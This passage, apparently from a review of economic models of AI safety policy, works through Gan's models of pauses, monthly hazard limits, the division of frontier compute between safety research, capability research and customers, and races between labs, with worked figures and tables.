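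This step is hard to defend as a measure of real safety research. The AI Futures Project doesn't attribute the fall to a pause. Its risk limit would also lead companies to withdraw misbehaving models, choose designs that are easier to inspect, and monitor their systems more closely. If those measures account for part of the fall, the true productivity of research is below Gan's fitted value.

### The shortest possible time to learn

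Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, 57 times the limit. The company therefore needs knowledge of at least

S = ln 57 = 4.05

before that model runs. With all its computing power in safety research, it learns at most 2.74 × 0.0861 = 0.236 a month, which takes

4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If productivity is *a* times the fitted value, the minimum is 17.2/*a* months, which is within the deadline only if *a* is at least 0.57. A regulator who can't rule out a lower value can't guarantee that both the risk limit and the deadline will be met, whatever order the company does its research in.

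A stricter limit adds fairly little time, because hazard falls exponentially with knowledge. At the fitted productivity, halving the limit adds 2.9 months to the minimum time. Lower research productivity has a larger effect. At half the fitted productivity, the strictest limit that Gan's formula allows within 30 months is about 0.08 a month, two-thirds higher than the scenario's limit.

The threshold of 0.57 is also generous, because it assumes the company can devote all its resources to safety for the full 30 months and still build the final model.

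### Learning first, then repeating the path

To find a policy that works in practice, Gan has the company stop capability research at the start and put all its computing power into safety for 12 months. The company then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late.

Growing computing power makes this cheap. After a year the company has four times as much, so it can match the original speed with a quarter of the original share. In general, if the company starts τ months late, then at every stage u of the path

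x₀·e^(−Gτ) · K(τ+u) = x₀ · K(u),

where x₀ is the original research share and G is the growth rate of computing power. With a year's delay, capability research needs 12.5 percent instead of 50. The remaining 87.5 percent can go to safety research, which then runs at 2.59 times its usual rate. At the fitted productivity, total knowledge by the end is

0.0861 × (12 × 2.74 + 18 × 2.59) = 6.84.

The company needs 4.74, which is the earlier 4.05 plus ln 2. The ln 2 is added because the last advance carries as much transition risk as state risk, which doubles the hazard. Dividing 4.74 by 6.84 gives 0.69, the lowest productivity at which the policy meets both the risk limit and the deadline. Gan leaves open whether any policy can meet both when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

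At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for full speed at the fitted productivity. But customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of their services. Services grow so fast in the scenario that this loss is about 1.8 times the value of everything customers would have received in the first two years at full speed.

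The company can also leave some computing power for customers while it repeats the path.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that works | Services lost over 5 years | Services lost over 2 years | Risk at fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| Learn 12 months, then return to the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |
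| Learn 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |

The last row is the cheapest policy of this type for a regulator who is sure that productivity is at least the fitted value. Better evidence about productivity would therefore save customers about two-thirds of the five-year cost. (Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power is the subject of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.)

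These thresholds depend on the deadline. If the regulator could allow only six months of delay, the same formulas would raise 0.57 to about 0.72 and 0.69 to about 0.91. They also depend on early knowledge staying useful. Gan represents transfer loss by letting knowledge fade as capability advances:

dS/dt = (new knowledge) − d · (dF/dt) · S.

If d = ln 2, half of the knowledge from the start remains at the end. Learning first then requires 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69 times, so it fails even if research is as productive as the scenario assumes.

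### What another month is worth

Keeping both promises doesn't settle when a pause reduces risk the most. Suppose that a company pauses briefly and then continues as it would have done anyway. Let m be the knowledge it gains in a month of pause, A the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead, and w the hazard rate while it stands still. A month's knowledge removes a fraction m of the hazard ahead, and the month itself costs w. The net saving is

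v = m·A − w.

With ordinary safety research, this starts at 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117. In the scenario, the first month of a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

A pause becomes less valuable later. After 15 months, three-quarters of the hazard is still ahead, so the benefit of the research is about 0.09, nearly as much as before. But the harm from pausing is now 0.053 a month, because the company is already running a dangerous model. From month 15.9 the harm is larger than the benefit, and a pause raises the risk. If the company moves its capability computing power into safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and a pause helps until month 16.7. If that computing power all goes to customers instead, a pause stops helping at month 14.8.

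In a pause of several months, later months reduce the hazard less than the first because less of it remains. A 12-month pause with ordinary safety research reduces the hazard as much as 7.5 months at the initial rate would. Multiplying 7.5 by 0.117 gives about 0.875, which is the fall from 1.386 to 0.511 that Gan used to fit the productivity.

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view of timing. It cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and when smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. The formula for v leaves out this help from smarter AI systems because it assumes a constant m, but Bostrom's model includes it as a burst of progress once AGI exists.

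### An early pause against a late one

Gan therefore tests what happens if safety research becomes more productive as capability rises, if knowledge fades, or both. The company pauses once for 12 months, moves the computing power it used for capabilities into safety research, and then repeats the rest of the path. Pausing later is better only if the additional protection for the remaining path outweighs both the protection given up before the pause and any extra hazard during it.

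| Productivity by the end | Knowledge kept from start to end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times the initial level | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times the initial level | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

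Every row assumes an initial risk of 75 percent. The best time to start changes much only when productivity triples and half of the knowledge is lost. Even then, waiting nine months lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

The reason is that a year of concentrated research achieves so much in this scenario. At the start, it adds 2.23 units of knowledge, which removes 89 percent of all later hazard if none of it fades. More productive research later can improve only slightly on that. If half of the knowledge fades, the early pause removes only 67 percent of the hazard at the end. At month 9.2, research is 22 percent more productive and 14 percent more of what it finds survives to the end, so a pause then removes 79 percent of the hazard at the end. Waiting adds little risk, because only about 6 percent of the hazard occurs in the first nine months.

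By the same reasoning, the result depends on the length of the pause. For a pause of a few days or weeks, Gan's formula for small changes favours some waiting if productivity triples, even when all the knowledge carries over. This is because a short pause leaves plenty of hazard for better research to remove.

The best start also depends on the speed of AI progress. When Gan stretches full-speed development to 36 months, capability stays near its starting level for longer. Losing half the knowledge is then enough to move the best start to month 21, though waiting until then gains only about one percentage point over pausing at once. With tripled productivity as well, the best start is month 26, and the gain is 6 points.

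### Dates that the limit rules out

A late pause may reduce total risk but still break the company's promise to keep monthly hazard under a limit. A start date is allowed only if the company has not exceeded the limit before then and the model it runs during the pause stays under the limit. The pause must also be long enough to keep the hazard under the limit afterward, but no longer than the deadline allows.

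The table applies these tests to the case in which productivity triples and half of the knowledge fades.

| Hazard limit per month | Pause needed if it starts at once | Allowed start dates for a 12-month pause | Best allowed start | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 35.5 months | None | | |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | Month 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 43.2 points |
| 0.30 | 16 months | Month 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 47.9 points |
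| 0.50 | 10.5 months | Month 0 to 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 47.9 points |

With a limit of 0.15, the company has to wait longer than would be best for total risk. If it pauses before month 13.5, 12 months of research can't protect the last models, because research isn't productive enough yet and too much of the knowledge fades. If it pauses after month 15.8, it has already exceeded the limit.

In this test, the company returns to ordinary safety research after its pause and gives the spare computing power to customers, and no date keeps it within the scenario's own risk limit. To meet a limit that strict, it has to keep most of that power in safety research while it develops the remaining models.

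### Waiting until the limit is reached

A company could also obey the limit by developing at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slowing down just enough to stay there. In Gan's simulation, this company moves the freed computing power into safety research. At the fitted productivity, it meets the same limit and deadline as the company that learns first, but its risk of catastrophe is 64.5 percent, compared with 8 percent for even the cheapest policy of learning first.

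A monthly limit allows this because it doesn't restrict how long the hazard stays high. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. The company that waits spends more than half of the 30 months at the limit, while the company that learns first reaches it only at the last milestone, if at all. Gan notes that a cap on cumulative hazard would bound the probability of catastrophe directly.

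The next table compares this behaviour with the other pacing rules, each set to cause 12 months of delay. The numbers are reductions in the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent, in percentage points, so a negative number means the probability rises.

| Rule | Gan's scenario | Half the productivity | Productivity triples | Half of knowledge lost | Safety research benefits from growing computing power |
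|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 | 35 | 63 | 47 | 71 |
| Pause, with the freed power going to safety | 55 | 35 | 55 | 42 | 68 |
| Pause, with all power going to customers | 12 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| Hazard limit, slowing down only when it binds | 11 | −21 | 65 | −2 | 74 |
| Only older models for AI research | 7 | −6 | 19 | 0 | 36 |

Minimum shares and the pause with safety research both move computing power into safety early, and they lower the risk in every column. The hazard limit gives the best result in two columns and the worst in two others. It does best where safety research becomes much more productive over time, as the AI Futures Project expects when it favours slowing down late. If productivity is half of what Gan assumed, the hazard limit makes catastrophe more likely than full speed does, because the company spends many extra months with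 a dangerous model and learns little in that time.

A rule that fixes shares of computing power delays AI by the same amount however productive safety research turns out to be, so productivity affects only the risk. If the regulator instead holds the hazard limit at 0.0492, lower productivity lengthens the delay, from 12 months at the fitted productivity to 25 months at half that and 52 months at a quarter, which is far past the deadline.

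### Pauses that teach nothing

Suppose safety research produces no knowledge. If computing power doesn't grow, a pause only adds exposure to the current model. But if computing power keeps growing, a company that pauses for a year has four times as much when it resumes. If the company again uses half of this for capability research, it progresses twice as fast at first and finishes only 5.2 months late. It then spends less time with each of the more dangerous later models.

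In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. A 12-month pause that starts at month 12.8 or later raises the probability, because the AI model in use by then is too dangerous to keep running for a year. If the pause starts at month 15, the increase is 7.7 percentage points.

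A steady slowdown has no such benefit when researchers learn nothing from their work. The minimum shares in the table would then raise the risk by 5.4 points, and the rule about older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

The benefit of catching up depends on transition risk rising only in proportion to speed (ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model). If risk rises more than proportionally, the rush after the pause adds risk and may cancel the gain. The AI Futures Project shares Bostrom's worry about unused computing power, but applies it to the end of an international agreement.

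A pause agreement can also become harder to sustain over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that pause together while their computing power keeps growing. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years, so each country has less and less time to notice cheating and respond. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause.

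### If the risk is lower

Many people would put the risk well below 75 percent. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100 and, as Jones does, cites survey medians of 5 to 10 percent. When Gan reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent, the productivity thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 don't change.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gan sets the limit so that a company that slows down only when it must will use the full year of delay. A lower hazard therefore comes with a stricter limit, and the final hazard is always 57 times the limit. If the regulator instead kept the limit at 0.0492, a lower hazard would make the task easier. The last two columns apply Gan's formula to that case.

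| Risk at full speed | Gan's matching limit per month | Minimum learning time if the limit stays at 0.0492 | Lowest productivity that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 10.5 months | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 6.2 months | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 3.2 months | 0.11 |

A pause achieves less if the assumed risk is lower. At a 5 percent risk, the first month of pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points instead of 3, while customers wait just as long. The dates between which a pause helps stay the same, because the hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still shrink together.

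### What the regulator would have to know

Gan assumes that the regulator can measure the hazard and that the company obeys, and neither is close to true today. If assessors underestimated the hazard tenfold, a company that seemed to obey the limit would have ln 10, or about 2.3, fewer units of safety knowledge than it needed. Even if it put all its computing power into safety research, it would need nearly ten more months to make up the difference.

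Under rules about shares of computing power, the regulator doesn't have to measure the hazard, but it still has to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two. It would therefore make companies publish the code and results of any research that counts as safety research, so that they gain little by disguising capability work as safety work. However, companies may then keep their secret production code out of those experiments, which makes the research less relevant to the systems they run.

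Gan lists further limits of the model. It assumes that computing power grows at the same rate under every rule, but a company held to a small research share might buy more chips to restore its speed. It also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the last milestone, for example because a system still under human control helps to align its successors. If danger continues after that point, knowledge gained late in development is useful for longer, and slowing down late becomes more attractive.

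This model includes the rival only as a fixed deadline. In Gan's paper on agreements, a racing rival develops its own AI, and a monthly hazard limit on the leading country lowers the risk from that country's systems but raises the risk for the world. The leader slows down at high levels of capability, which gives the rival time to catch up at those levels with less safety knowledge.

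## Taking compute for safety from customers or from capability research (Gan)

Under Gan's learn-first policies, customers could go without any service for 30 months. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan caps that loss in advance and asks who should give up the computing power that safety research needs. The company, scenario and 12-month deadline are the same, but there is no monthly hazard limit. Instead, the regulator minimizes the probability of catastrophe while keeping customers' loss of service within the cap.

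The main service budget is 11.5 percent of the services customers would receive during the 18 months of full-speed development, or about two months' worth. That is about 0.4 percent of their services over five years, compared with 4 to 13 percent under the policies of learning first.

Gan values services by the square root of customers' computing power times the quality of the models. Quadrupling customers' computing power therefore only doubles the value of their services, and each further cut of the same size hurts customers more than the last. If all the extra computing power for safety research comes from customers at a steady rate, the regulator can lower their share from 45 to 35.2 percent within the budget, which raises the share for safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent.

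### What each source costs

If the compute for safety comes from customers, every capability still arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share, but each percentage point taken from research delays the end of development by 0.11 months, or about three days.

In Gan's scenario, the safety knowledge gained during the delay removes more than five times as much hazard as the extra state risk adds. A percentage point of compute taken from capability research therefore lowers cumulative hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. This advantage disappears if safety productivity is below about a sixth of the value Gan fitted to the scenario.

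Delay also hurts customers because better models reach them later. It may postpone a large increase in service too, since once development ends, some or all of the half of computing power used for capability research could go to customers. Gan considers the two extremes, in which customers can use either all of that half, which raises their share of computing power from 45 to 95 percent, or none of it.

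Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a share offering, which Gan cites, partly supports both. It describes computing power as one pool that the company can direct to any use, but warns that leased infrastructure may be poorly suited to later needs.

The next table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of computing power to safety research, starting from 14.8 percent. It expresses lost services as a share of what customers would receive during full-speed development.

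| Who pays | Fall in cumulative hazard | Services lost | Fall in hazard per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed computing power | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

So customers are the cheaper source if they can use all the freed computing power, and capability research is cheaper if they can use none. To find the break-even point, let i be the customers' share just before development ends and i_c their share afterwards. Because of the square root, the end of development raises the value of their services by a proportion

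√(i_c/i) − 1.

With i at 35.2 percent, the increase is 64 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second. The two sources are equally cheap when the increase is 34 percent, which corresponds to

i_c = 0.352 × 1.34² ≈ 0.635.

Compute for safety should therefore come from customers if they will receive more than 63.5 percent of computing power after development ends. If they will receive less, it should come from capability research as well.

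The comparison is easy to distort. Suppose a model assumed that customers got 93 percent of computing power while a company developed slowly, but only 45 percent once development ended. Customers would then gain from delay, and a rule of very slow development could appear to cut the probability of catastrophe to 39 percent within the same budget. Gan calls this gain spurious because it comes from denying customers computing power that nobody else needs after development ends.

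### What moves the threshold

The 63.5 percent figure depends on several of Gan's assumptions. The table shows how the figure changes when one assumption is changed at a time. A threshold above 100 percent means that taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much computing power customers can use.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
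| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power, instead of 50% | 97% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 47% |
| Safety research starts with 18%, instead of 5% | 91% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, instead of half | 116% |
| Services rise in value with the fourth root of computing power and quality, instead of the square root | 240% |
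| The service budget is 34.5%, instead of 11.5% | 107% |
| Safety productivity is a tenth of the fitted value | 38% |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, instead of 18 | 61% |

If capability research already has most of the computing power, losing one percentage point barely slows it, so little is lost from the delay. If safety researchers learn mostly without dedicated computing power, extra time helps them more than extra chips. If the budget is large, customers have already given up so much computing power that a further cut hurts them a lot.

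The threshold is the same whether full speed carries a 5 or a 90 percent probability of catastrophe, because the hazard removed by taking compute from each source grows in the same proportion.

The most uncertain assumption is about how fast the value of extra AI services falls. Gan cites evidence that when the price of AI output drops by 1 percent, customers buy only slightly over 1 percent more. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to customers, the value of extra services falls much faster than the square root implies, and the compute for safety should always come from capability research. But this evidence covers the short run, and customers may find many more uses for cheap AI over several years.

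Capability research's starting share of computing power is easier to check. Once that share exceeds 64 percent, the computing power for safety research should come from capability research, even if customers could use all the freed computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the remaining 73 percent that extra safety research at Anthropic should come from slowing capability research.

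That 73 percent also includes free users. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. If safety research takes about 6 percent of that, as Anthropic's measurements suggest, at least 62 percent of the total is left, and some of this is internal use that may be unrelated to capability research. The accounts therefore don't show which side of 64 percent Anthropic is on. The answer can also change within a year. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025.

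Safety concerns already delay some capability research. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

### What the budget buys

With the baseline budget, a steady 14.8 percent share for safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the regulator can vary the share as capability advances, the probability falls to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. The best rule that Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and reduces the share at each step, bringing it back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint, around month 15.

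If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. A 10 percent risk falls to about 5 percent.

The next table shows the probability of catastrophe when full speed carries a 75 percent risk and the regulator can vary the shares over time.

| Services lost | Only customers pay | Research may also pay; customers can use all freed computing power | Research may also pay; they can use none |
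|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 14.5% |

At the smallest budget, choosing the right time for safety research lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points, while choosing correctly between customers and capability research as the source of compute lowers it by at most 1. The source matters much more when the budget is large. The best rules then slow capability research mainly at the start. This gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each later capability level, and it adds exposure only to models that are still fairly safe.

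### Why safety research should come early

The timing result follows from comparing the value of the last percentage point of computing power in each use. On the best path, that point is worth as much in safety research as it is to customers, because otherwise the regulator could do better by moving it.

In safety research, the point is worth the knowledge it adds times the hazard still ahead. For customers, its value grows over time, since one percent of a larger stock means more chips and each chip runs a better model. Both uses have square-root returns, so the value of the last point falls with the square root of the share already there. Setting the two values equal gives

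a·A/√s = k·B/√i,

which rearranges to

s/i = [a·A/(k·B)]².

Here s and i are the shares of computing power that go to safety research and to customers, *a* is safety productivity, and A is the hazard still ahead. B is the discounted value to customers of a given share of computing power at that date, and k is a constant that reflects how tight the service budget is.

A shrinks as the dangerous period passes, and B grows. Growth in computing power alone raises B by about 5.5 percent a month after discounting, which lowers the ratio s/i by at least 10 percent a month. Better models lower it further. By month 15 at full speed, growth in computing power has multiplied B by about 2.3 and better models have multiplied it by another 1.8, while A has fallen to about three-quarters of its starting value. The formula then implies that s/i, the computing power for safety research relative to that for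 customers, should be about a thirtieth of its starting value.

The ratio could rise instead if safety productivity grew fast enough. Model quality rises tenfold over the period, which multiplies B by √10, or 3.16. If productivity rises steadily with capability, it must rise more than 3.16-fold over the whole period for the ratio to rise at any date. Even that may not be enough, because productivity must also outpace the growth in computing power and the decline in the hazard. The threefold rise that Gan tests can't reverse the result by itself, but it could when combined with a transfer loss of one-half, because knowledge gained later then loses less of its value before the most dangerous models arrive. The same combination favoured a later pause in Gan's first paper.

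Bostrom assumes a much larger rise. In his five-year scenario, the safety windfall makes safety research more than twenty times as productive for a few months. A rise that large would justify moving computing power back into safety research then, so the case for early research depends on the windfall being small or absent.

### Why growth models put safety later

In the growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, the share of effort going to safety rises as society gets richer, at least when γ is high enough. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions.

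The first is that the service budget gives a unit of services the same weight at every date, however much customers already have. In the growth models, giving up 1 percent of consumption reduces well-being in proportion to c^(1−γ). Gan's square root corresponds to a γ of 0.5, so a fixed percentage of services becomes more valuable as services grow. With γ above 1, as in the growth models, it becomes less valuable, so people lose less well-being by giving it up for safety. If Gan valued services that way, growing computing power would favour safety research over customers. The ratio could then rise or fall, because it also depends on the hazard still ahead and on how the customers' share changes.

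The second assumption is that danger ends with the period of rapid development, so the remaining hazard eventually falls to zero. In the growth models, society faces danger for centuries, so safety knowledge keeps much of its value. If some danger continues after Gan's period of rapid development, knowledge gained late in that period still protects against it. The ratio then falls more slowly, but it doesn't rise unless productivity rises.

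The third assumption is that learning depends on the share of computing power in safety research, not the amount. A 5 percent share adds as much knowledge at the end as at the start, even though by the end it contains eight times as many chips. In Aschenbrenner's model, a constant share of a growing population means more safety scientists. If the amount also mattered in Gan's model, with the same square-root returns, growth in computing power would raise the value of both uses equally and cancel out of the ratio. The ratio would still fall in the scenario, because models improve and less hazard remains.

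Only the first assumption can reverse the result when Gan changes it alone, so the disagreement is mostly about how quickly extra AI services lose their value. Evidence from AI prices suggests that γ is close to 1. If so, growth in computing power would do little to strengthen the case for giving compute to customers. The one remaining reason to do safety research early would be that more of the hazard still lies ahead.

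### How much goes to safety now

Gan assumes that safety research starts with a 5 percent share, and outsiders have had little to check this against. A commenter in the forum thread *how much of ai labs research is safety* points out that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so outsiders can't work out the actual share from published papers.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute. Anthropic's first figures cover the week of July 13 to 20. About 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety that week, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6 to 12 percent, depending on the type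 of research.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computing power. Anthropic also expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down together.

Gan's 5 percent is a share of all computing power, including the part used to serve customers, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent. The table puts the figures on roughly the same basis.

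| | Safety's share of research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | about 6% |
| Gan's starting point | 9% |
| Gan's best steady rule when customers pay | 23% |
| Proposal by Bengio and colleagues | at least 33% |

The 2024 proposal, which Gan cites, covers spending on both safety and ethical use, so it isn't strictly about computing power. On this comparison, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of research almost fourfold to match Gan's steady rule.

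In 2023, OpenAI made a pledge that sounds larger, committing 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. That was a fixed amount, so its share of the company's computing power would shrink as the company acquired more. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 percent of its present stock is only 2.5 percent of its stock three years later. Gan's rules use shares of current computing power, so the amount for safety research grows with the company.

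### Safety research that also advances capability

Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. This overlap complicates any rule about what share of compute goes to safety, even if the regulator can see exactly how the company uses its chips.

Gan tests 13 possible versions of safety research, which differ in productivity, transfer loss and other respects. The regulator must choose constant shares of compute without knowing which version is true. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.3 percentage points over the lowest that an informed regulator could achieve with constant shares. Customers lose the same amount under a given rule in all ten, so the regulator knows in advance which rules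 keep that loss acceptable. More safety research is also nearly always worth having in these versions.

If safety productivity is a quarter of the fitted value and the underlying danger is unchanged, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 98 to 97 percent, and even an informed regulator with the same budget could do no better.

In the other three versions, a unit of computing power in safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a unit in capability research. With 14.5 percent of computing power in safety research, capability then advances almost 2 percent faster. This raises the probability of catastrophe by only about half a percentage point, to 59 percent. But customers get better models sooner, so they lose less under the rule than the budget allows. A regulator who knew this could use the rest of the budget for more safety research and lower the probability to about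 53 percent.

When customers can use all the freed computing power, a regulator who doesn't know whether safety research advances capability can lose up to 5.9 percentage points. Finding out would remove that loss. Finding out whether safety research is productive wouldn't reduce the worst-case loss, because it wouldn't change the choices available to the regulator. This result depends on the assumed figure of one-fifth and on the regulator having only one decision to make, so it doesn't show that measuring safety productivity has little value in general. In Gan's first paper, the regulator can't guarantee the hazard limit without knowing how productive safety research is.

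Gan notes that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running it for customers, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. Anthropic plans its computing power as a whole, not by type of work, and its 6 percent estimate relies on staff's best-effort labels for a single week. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires internal controls and independent audits but reserves no computing power for safety research. To apply Gan's rules, the auditors would have to check how each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and how much its safety work also speeds up capability.

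## What competition between developers does to the timing of safety research

Gan's rules for dividing computing power apply to one company at a time. In practice, several companies are racing, and a company that slows down can't count on its rivals to do the same. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of leading the market, while everyone shares the extra danger. Shulman raised this objection to models with a single planner, and a separate group of models covers this competition directly.

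### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this competition in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability (how quickly it could develop transformative AI without precautions) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

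Suppose a team also gets nothing if a rival wins, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team can choose a safety level only as high as its lead over the second. With two teams, that lead averages one third, so the average risk of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, the top two are closer together and the risk is 83 percent. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead.

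Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add market structure to this kind of race and find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This suggests that breaking up a leading AI company could raise the risk. But their firms, too, choose between speed and safety only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down, and the model can't show when safety research should happen.

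### Why three labs go faster than they would together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, working paper, November 2026) models three labs in the 18-month scenario of the earlier papers. Each lab gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses a constant share for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

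Let V be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. If all the labs slow down together, nobody's odds of winning change. The only cost of waiting is then the discount rate r, 0.25 percent a month, so the labs keep slowing down until V falls to that level. A lab that slows down alone removes only V/N, where N is the number of labs, because the other labs' systems are as dangerous as before. It also loses some of its chance of winning. It accepts another month of delay only if

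V ≥ N·r + κ·(N−1)·π,

where κ measures how much early arrival improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the right side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the joint threshold.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of development | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
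| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The extra time matters because safety knowledge grows month by month. At the fitted productivity, safety knowledge reduces the hazard of the final model to 21 percent of what it would otherwise be if labs race, and to 0.3 percent after 69 months.

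Gan chose κ to make the labs develop at the scenario's pace, so the speed of the race isn't a prediction. It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the prize and how much from each lab ignoring most of the harm, because the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize's reward for speed first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

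The common rule isn't socially optimal either, because it maximises the labs' own expected gains and leaves out their customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

### Safety research in a race

Labs in a race offset part of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each month of delay is now slightly less valuable, so the labs raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Jones's planner reacted similarly by running a safer AI for longer.

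The same thing happens if a regulator requires every lab to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety research. The labs use the rest for capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk is 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4 percent. A minimum safety share therefore achieves much less if labs can still take computing power from customers to speed up capability research.

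A single cautious lab does little to change this. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if all three followed the rule.

Gan finds one other way to reach the coordinated pace, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research adds. In practice, publication would be delayed and incomplete, and it would help foreign rivals.

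### Waiting for safety to catch up

Labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it. A real lab could slow down as long as its rivals do too, and speed up again if they don't.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the goal of such restraint is to keep the safety range, the capabilities that developers can handle safely, ahead of the capability frontier, the most advanced AI in existence. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same framework. Safety research extends the safety range, but this protects nobody if developers build AI beyond it. Developers also need to know where the range ends and be able to hold back when they get there, and competition makes holding back harder.

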